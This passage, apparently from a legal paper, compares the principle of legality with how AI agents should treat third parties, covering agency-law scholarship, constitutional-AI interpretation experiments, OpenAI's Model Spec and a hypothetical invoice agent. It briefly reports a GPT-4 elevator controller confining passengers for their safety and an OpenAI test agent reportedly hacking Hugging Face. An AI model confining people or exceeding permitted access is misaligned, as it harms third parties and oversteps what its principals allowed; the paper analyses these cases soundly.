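Elliott is right that the strength of the presumption varies, and the decided cases are hard to reconcile with Sales's fixed standard. The cases give less support to Elliott's explanation that the strength depends on the importance of the right. *Raymond* and *Evans*, which both concerned the authority of the courts, suggest that it sometimes does in England. The Australian cases suggest that it often depends on which judges are sitting.

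Protecting every listed right equally strongly is easier for drafters, because they know they must deal specifically with any right on the list. But it makes protection depend entirely on whether a right is listed. In *R (O)*, the case about a child's citizenship fee, the claim failed on that question. With a graded presumption, the judges could have asked whether the Immigration Act 2014 made it reasonably clear that a fee could make citizenship unaffordable for a child. She might still have lost, but they would have had to answer her actual complaint.

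Grading makes prediction harder in a different way, because a drafter must guess how heavily a court will weigh a right as well as whether it counts as fundamental. No court has published a ranking, and judges would probably struggle to agree on one. Cardell-Oliver objects that Parliament, as well as the courts, should be able to find out what the presumption requires. Stating a few grades would meet much of this objection. Judges might demand specific words for settled rights and accept a clear statutory purpose for doubtful ones, as long as they said which standard they were applying.

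Drafters can avoid most of the uncertainty by naming the right they want to remove, which should be enough however strongly it is protected. *Evans* is an awkward exception, because three judges wanted section 53 to be clearer about overriding a court, even though its drafters had plainly thought about overriding decisions on disclosure.

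## What does this suggest for AI agents whose actions affect third parties?

A legislative drafter can name the right she wants to remove, but people seldom instruct AI agents that carefully. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that can send emails, change files or spend money to reach a goal, with little supervision. An instruction such as "Cut our delivery costs" is as general as many statutory powers, and carrying it out can affect third parties, meaning people who had no part in instructing the agent. The agent, or whoever wrote its rules, has to work out which of those people's interests the instruction does not authorise it to harm.

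An exchange with OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how this can go wrong. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 played an elevator controller bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. An earlier passenger had said that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple who seemed not to know this got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety, letting them out only when the prompt later said that time had passed. A person who did this would probably be liable for false imprisonment. Asimov's laws don't protect liberty, so they gave GPT-4 no separate reason to open the doors.

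That was only a conversation, but CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that during testing, an autonomous OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a third-party company that hosts AI models.

### Agency law and its third parties

Some legal scholars have turned to agency law, the law about people who act for others, such as estate agents and company directors. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail platform in a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, whether any unstated limits apply, and when it should come back for consent. Agency law starts from what the principal, the person giving the instructions, has agreed to and can control.

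Kolt argues that the usual ways of managing human agents, incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may work poorly on AI agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and operate at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability.

Agency law is a better guide to what the user wants than to what third parties are owed. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) note that agency relationships usually involve a third party. They think computer science has neglected the duties of loyalty and of avoiding conflicts of interest, and want developers to build these duties into AI agents. But an agent owes loyalty to its principal, and a perfectly loyal agent might read a competitor's letters. Tort and criminal law are the competitor's main protection against a human agent. A clerk who breaks into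 an office is liable even if his employer told him to.

Desai and Riedl also warn against treating software as if it were an employee. They use agency law to specify harms to avoid, then look for engineering solutions. One solution is the API, an interface through which one program can make certain requests to another. An online shop can offer an API that accepts orders but gives no access to customer records. This protects the customers however the agent interprets its instructions, provided that the shop has set up the interface correctly.

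*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader use of law. Developers could design AI systems to obey the rules that would apply to a human doing the same thing, so that an agent selling a product would not make fraudulent claims about it. They could also use lawyers' methods of interpretation for situations that no rule covers, and legal concepts as models for making AI systems reliable and trustworthy. Similarly, legislation in California and New York describes certain AI risks as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

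Kolt and colleagues call compliance with law a "critical lower bound", which is fair because much lawful conduct still harms other people. An agent that books every free appointment at a clinic so that its user can choose one later may break no law. They also point out that somebody must decide which country's law applies, and the affected person may live in a different country from the user and the developer.

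These papers start from agency law, the general law and American methods of interpretation. Any lesson for AI agents from the principle of legality is an inference from judgments about ministers, police officers and prison governors, not a finding about software.

### Fifty-six rules and five judges

Experiments by He and colleagues give some evidence about how AI models interpret general rules. They concern constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposed in 2022. People write a list of principles, which the developers call a constitution. A model criticises and revises its own answers using a principle drawn at random from the list. A model also judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and training then pushes the system towards the preferred answers. If the judging models interpret a principle differently, they push the system towards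 different answers.

The researchers took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 and reworded them as rules beginning "Your response must". They asked five openly available AI models whether chatbot replies in 1,000 conversations complied with each rule. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of a million real ones. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule on equality and discrimination, and another on desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85% of them.

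The researchers used entropy to measure how divided the five judges were. If a share *p* of the judges thinks a reply complies and the rest think it does not, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when all five agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

In one experiment, the researchers tested twelve instructions for reading the rules, modelled on American approaches to statutes, on the five rules that had divided the judges most. One instruction was to read narrowly, sticking to the text, and another was to read broadly, in light of the rule's purpose. The other ten came from canons of interpretation, the rules of thumb that courts use for reading statutes. For each rule, disagreement was highest or nearly highest without any instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making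 assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the one about humanity's benefit.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the rules instead. One model judged each reply under each of twelve instructions, while a smaller model proposed new wordings. The researchers chose wordings that reduced disagreement on the five rules where the twelve readings differed most. They measured the average entropy on the 5,000 test conversations, which they had not used in the rewriting.

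| Subject of the rule | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation, family, property and association | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression, assembly and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The second rule matters most here because it is the closest to a list of third parties' rights. It originally required a response to "respect" everyone's privacy, property and so on, and now requires it not to "infringe upon" them. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen rewordings saw no substantial change in meaning. A lawyer might see one, since respecting someone's privacy can require positive steps, while not infringing it usually requires only restraint. The old torts mostly require restraint, such as staying off other people's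 land and not laying hands on them.

Most chatbot conversations probably have nothing to do with anyone's property. Judges can disagree about whether a soup recipe "respects" property rights, but it plainly does not infringe them. Constitutional AI has no explicit check on whether a rule applies to the situation, as He et al. point out. That check is the first step under the principle of legality, and part of the improvement probably came from wording that made the check easier.

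The numbers measure agreement, and judges can agree on a bad reading. He et al. accept that their method does not guarantee the meaning that the rule's author intended. They also tested only what chatbots wrote, not what agents do when they have access to, for example, a company's accounts. By default, all five models tended to read the rules broadly. A broad reading of a rule that protects strangers gives them more protection, but an agent that read its user's instructions just as broadly would assume it had more authority over those strangers. Judges applying the principle of legality read a power narrowly where it affects a right, and the experiments don't show that models would do this unprompted.

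### What two developers name

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which sets out the company's rules for its models, gives each rule a level that determines who can override it. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation. Users and developers can override user-level rules if they do so explicitly, and context alone can override guidelines. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this chain of command also covers instructions with missing details, which an agent must fill in while controlling its effects on the world.

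Some of the root rules in the 2025 version protect named interests of third parties. Models must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, and they must respect creators' intellectual property. They must not give detailed steps for activities that could harm people or property, or help to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. Applying even these rules takes some judgement, because whether information is private depends partly on context, as with a mayor's personal phone number, which is private although her office number is public.

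For other effects on strangers, OpenAI relied on a standard that also covered users. An agent had to keep its side effects small and in proportion to its task, and prefer methods that were "minimally disruptive" and easy to reverse. OpenAI also told models to consider third parties' plausible preferences when interpreting an instruction.

One rule in the 2025 version comes close to the principle of legality. OpenAI prohibited high-risk activities, such as hacking and deception, "unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". General words were not enough, and there was no exception for necessary implication, so on its face the rule was as strict as the test Lord Bridge proposed in *Raymond v Honey*. The rule did not distinguish between authority to deceive the user's own staff, for example in a security test, and authority to deceive a stranger, though OpenAI's rules on law and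 harm might still have ruled out deceiving the stranger.

OpenAI has since updated the document several times, and on 29 October 2026 it reorganised the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimising harm includes keeping firm safety boundaries and attending to foreseeable consequences. Care means attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. Those affected include strangers, but how much a stranger's circumstances should count against a user's wishes is left to judgement.

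Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports a change that may matter more to third parties. The rule on controlling side effects was a root rule in 2025 and is now a user-level rule. If the levels still work as they did, a user can switch it off with an explicit instruction. Other rules may still stop the worst harms, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the new document.

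Anthropic's 2023 constitution named more interests and gave less guidance about them. The principles that He and colleagues reworded include life, liberty and personal security, freedom from discrimination, and the rule on privacy, reputation, property and association. These closely follow the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Reputation and association appear on only one of the five Australian lists. The principles were written for choosing the better of two replies, and a rule that a reply must support liberty does not obviously govern an agent's access to a filing system. A principle on liberty also came with no exceptions, and no ranking settled conflicts between it and a principle on safety. Anthropic has since written a new constitution, so this comparison covers how it first listed such interests, not how it trains Claude today.

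### The timber merchant's messages

Suppose a furniture maker tells its agent to "clear the backlog of disputed invoices". There are 200 of them, and the agent can use the company's accounts, its email and an online workspace the company shares with suppliers. In one dispute, a timber merchant has billed £8,400 for a load that the furniture maker says was short.

The agent searches the workspace for the delivery number. The results include a private thread between two employees of the merchant's firm, because someone there set a permission wrongly. The preview cuts off after "we both know that load was". The rest of the thread would probably settle the dispute, but it might also contain the merchant's lowest prices and one employee's account of her divorce. The instruction does not mention messages. Should the agent open the thread?

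Suppose a closed list forbids the agent to bypass security, take money without authority, damage files, make false statements or reveal personal information. The thread opens with a click, so the agent bypasses no security, and it can read the messages without revealing them to anybody. No entry applies, so the agent opens the thread. If the list had included other people's private correspondence, the agent would have stopped. As with the restaurant owner and the inspector, who loses depends on a single entry. The list at least makes the result predictable. The furniture maker can check in advance what the agent may do, and the merchant's lawyer can later point to the missing entry.

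Under an open standard, the agent must act proportionately and with care for those affected. The argument for opening the thread is that it is one conversation, the merchant may be cheating, and the agent could ignore the part about the divorce. The argument against is that the employees plainly did not mean customers to read it, and reading it cannot be undone. The standard in OpenAI's 2025 rules is least helpful here, because OpenAI's examples of side effects include payments, sent emails, deleted files and wider permissions, but not simply reading something. The list was not complete, so a model could have counted reading as a side effect, but it would have had to infer that.

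Different models, or the same model on different days, could reasonably reach different answers. The agent may face the same question in twenty other disputes and open the thread in some of them. The standard also leaves the weighing to software that is working for one side, and no one represents the merchant's employees unless the agent does.

A third design combines a list with a test for additions. The developer lists the settled interests and gives a reason for protecting each. If a step would affect an unlisted interest, the agent checks whether the reason for protecting a listed one applies equally, whether the affected person could complain if a human did the same thing, and whether it can state the protection as a simple rule. If all three are true, the agent provisionally protects the interest and reports the case to someone who can decide whether to add it to the list.

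The furniture maker's agent would find the ban on bypassing security and the reason for it, that people keep things in private accounts on the understanding that outsiders will stay out. That reason also applies to the thread, because the employees were relying on the same understanding when the permission failed. They could complain if a clerk read it, and in some countries they might have a claim for breach of confidence. It is also easy to state a rule against reading messages between other people unless one of them or the law allows it.

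So the agent leaves the thread closed, asks the merchant for the signed delivery note and gets on with the other 199 invoices. It still has to decide what to do about the half-line in the preview. The law faces the same problem with the immunities that replace the privilege against self-incrimination. A use immunity would stop the agent from quoting the line to the merchant, but would let it follow up the hint by requesting the note. A derivative use immunity would also stop it from following up the hint. But the agent could request the note under either rule, because doing so is ordinary in such a dispute.

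The third design has drawbacks. The agent will sometimes hold back when nobody would have minded, and the dispute may stay open for weeks, leaving an honest merchant waiting for £8,400. The result also depends on how well the developer has written the reasons, because an agent can stretch a vague reason as easily as a vague standard.

### What the cases suggest for a list

The interests that people could already sue over are the easiest to list, because centuries of court decisions have settled what they cover. A developer can write "do not take goods or money", "do not damage property" and "do not confine anybody" without inventing anything. An agent following the last rule would have let the couple out of the elevator.

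But a common-law list of rights is weakest on information, which is what software agents mostly handle. It protects land against trespass by police, but courts are still cautious about a general right to privacy, and an accounts agent is more likely to misuse information than to trespass. The narrower right that stops people from using information for a purpose other than the one they got it for is a better model for an entry on the list than a general right to privacy. It would stop an agent from selling a customer's address, but it would not cover the merchant's thread, which nobody gave to the furniture maker for any purpose.

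An entry also needs a stated reason. Laws's definition in *Witham* explained what follows from calling a right constitutional, but it did not help him with Mrs Lightfoot's bankruptcy petition, so he had to ask what access to the courts is for. Similarly, an agent that has only the words "private messages" cannot tell whether they cover an automatic notice that a lorry has left the depot, or the merchant's internal discussion of its prices. If the reason is the dignity of the people writing, messages about the divorce are protected and the price discussion perhaps is not. That would resemble the Australian ruling that companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. If the reason is that people must be able to discuss their business frankly, as clients do with lawyers, both are protected.

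Examples can help convey a reason if they are difficult enough. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have "overdetermined answers", so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. English and Australian judges have fewer examples than they would like, but those examples are hard because people rarely pay to appeal an easy case.

Developers need to decide how strongly to protect each interest when they add it to the list. As with the presumption, giving every interest the same strict protection gives developers a reason to leave doubtful ones off, while varying the strength without stating it makes the protection hard to predict. OpenAI's levels in effect state how strong each protection is. The change to the side-effects rule shows that a developer can keep a protection on the list but weaken it considerably by moving it to a level where the user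 can override it.

For agents, it would probably help to define the grades by who can lift the protection. The user can give up her own interests, such as the tidiness of her files. Only the affected person or the law can lift the protection for an interest such as the privacy of the merchant's thread, so the furniture maker could not open the thread by typing "read it". Nobody in the conversation should be able to lift the protection against violence.

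Somebody must also be able to revise the list. Judges have changed their list of fundamental rights, as with native title, and Parliaments have changed the results of judges' decisions, as when the UK Parliament legislated about drivers who got home before the police reached them. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec much faster than any court revises its list. Its *Model Release Notes* record changes in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and the October 2026 version followed about ten weeks later.

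Who gets to ask for a change is a bigger problem than speed. A litigant who loses a right can argue in public that it belongs on the list, and a judge must answer with reasons. OpenAI invites public comment and drew on public input for some of its 2025 changes, but the merchant's employees may never learn that an agent read their thread. Kolt et al. say that the choice of principles for AI systems is often opaque and lacks enough public scrutiny. He et al. add that developers keep no equivalent of the legislative record that helps judges see what an ambiguous rule was for. Publishing the reason for each entry and giving third parties a way to complain would help provide both the scrutiny and the record.

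The agent should not revise the list during a task. Judges do something like this when they recognise a right in the case before them, but the losing party can appeal. OpenAI's 2025 rules required a model to follow the version it was trained on and ignore later or alternative ones. The test for additions is compatible with that caution if it can only make the agent hold back. The agent may treat the thread as protected until someone decides whether it is, but it may not decide that a listed interest no longer counts.

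### Where the comparison with Parliament fails

Under the principle of legality, Parliament must use clear words to override fundamental rights, which it already has the power to do. A user often has no such power over a stranger. The furniture maker can let its agent read its own staff's work email, within the limits of employment and privacy law, but it cannot give anyone permission to read the merchant's. A clearer instruction would not change this, because the furniture maker has no authority over the merchant's interest.

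A user is therefore more like a prison governor than like Parliament. The governor in *Raymond* had a general power to run a prison, but it did not allow him to take away a prisoner's access to the courts, however clearly he worded his orders. On this comparison, an agent should check whether its user could lawfully authorise a step before checking whether she has done so. A rule that allows hacking or deception on explicit authorisation leaves out the first check, unless another rule requires it.

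Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can decide what their models will do, but no one elected them to decide what a third party, such as a timber merchant, must put up with. Legislatures can decide that, subject to their constitutions, which is one of the better arguments for making existing law the minimum standard for AI agents.

The two justifications for the presumption do not apply equally well to AI agents. Justice O'Connor's justification was that Parliament probably did not mean to remove the right. This reasoning fits users fairly well, since most people who ask an agent for help with invoices do not want it to quietly search somebody's correspondence. OpenAI made a similar assumption in 2025 when it told models to presume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person. An agent that reads general instructions narrowly will usually do what its user would have wanted.

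Lord Hoffmann's justification, that clear words have political consequences, applies poorly to users. Someone who types "read their messages" faces no political opposition or press scrutiny, and very likely nobody else will see the words. Explicit instructions do leave a record, which would make it easier to hold the user responsible and fits the visibility and liability that Kolt wants. But the record helps the third party only if they find out what happened and have a claim.

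Courts also hear argument before they decide, whereas an agent acts at once. In *UNISON* the judges had household budgets and years of figures on tribunal claims, and lawyers on each side explained what they meant. The furniture maker's agent has only half a line of preview text. If a court later finds that the merchant's employees were entitled to privacy, it may award them damages, but it cannot make the furniture maker forget the merchant's prices. Glencore faced a similar problem when its stolen documents reached the tax office.

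Agents can borrow the practice from *Cooper v Wandsworth* of hearing a person before pulling his house down. The furniture maker's agent could write to the merchant, explain the dispute and ask for evidence, which would take a day or two in a dispute that has already lasted months. It cannot do this at every step. OpenAI warned in 2025 that users who must confirm trivial things learn to approve everything, and suppliers who got a question about every invoice would probably stop reading the questions. Asking makes most sense where the step is hard to reverse and the other person can answer in time. An agent that controls an elevator or trades shares may have only seconds, so whoever writes its rules has to consider the arguments beforehand, including those the people affected would have made.
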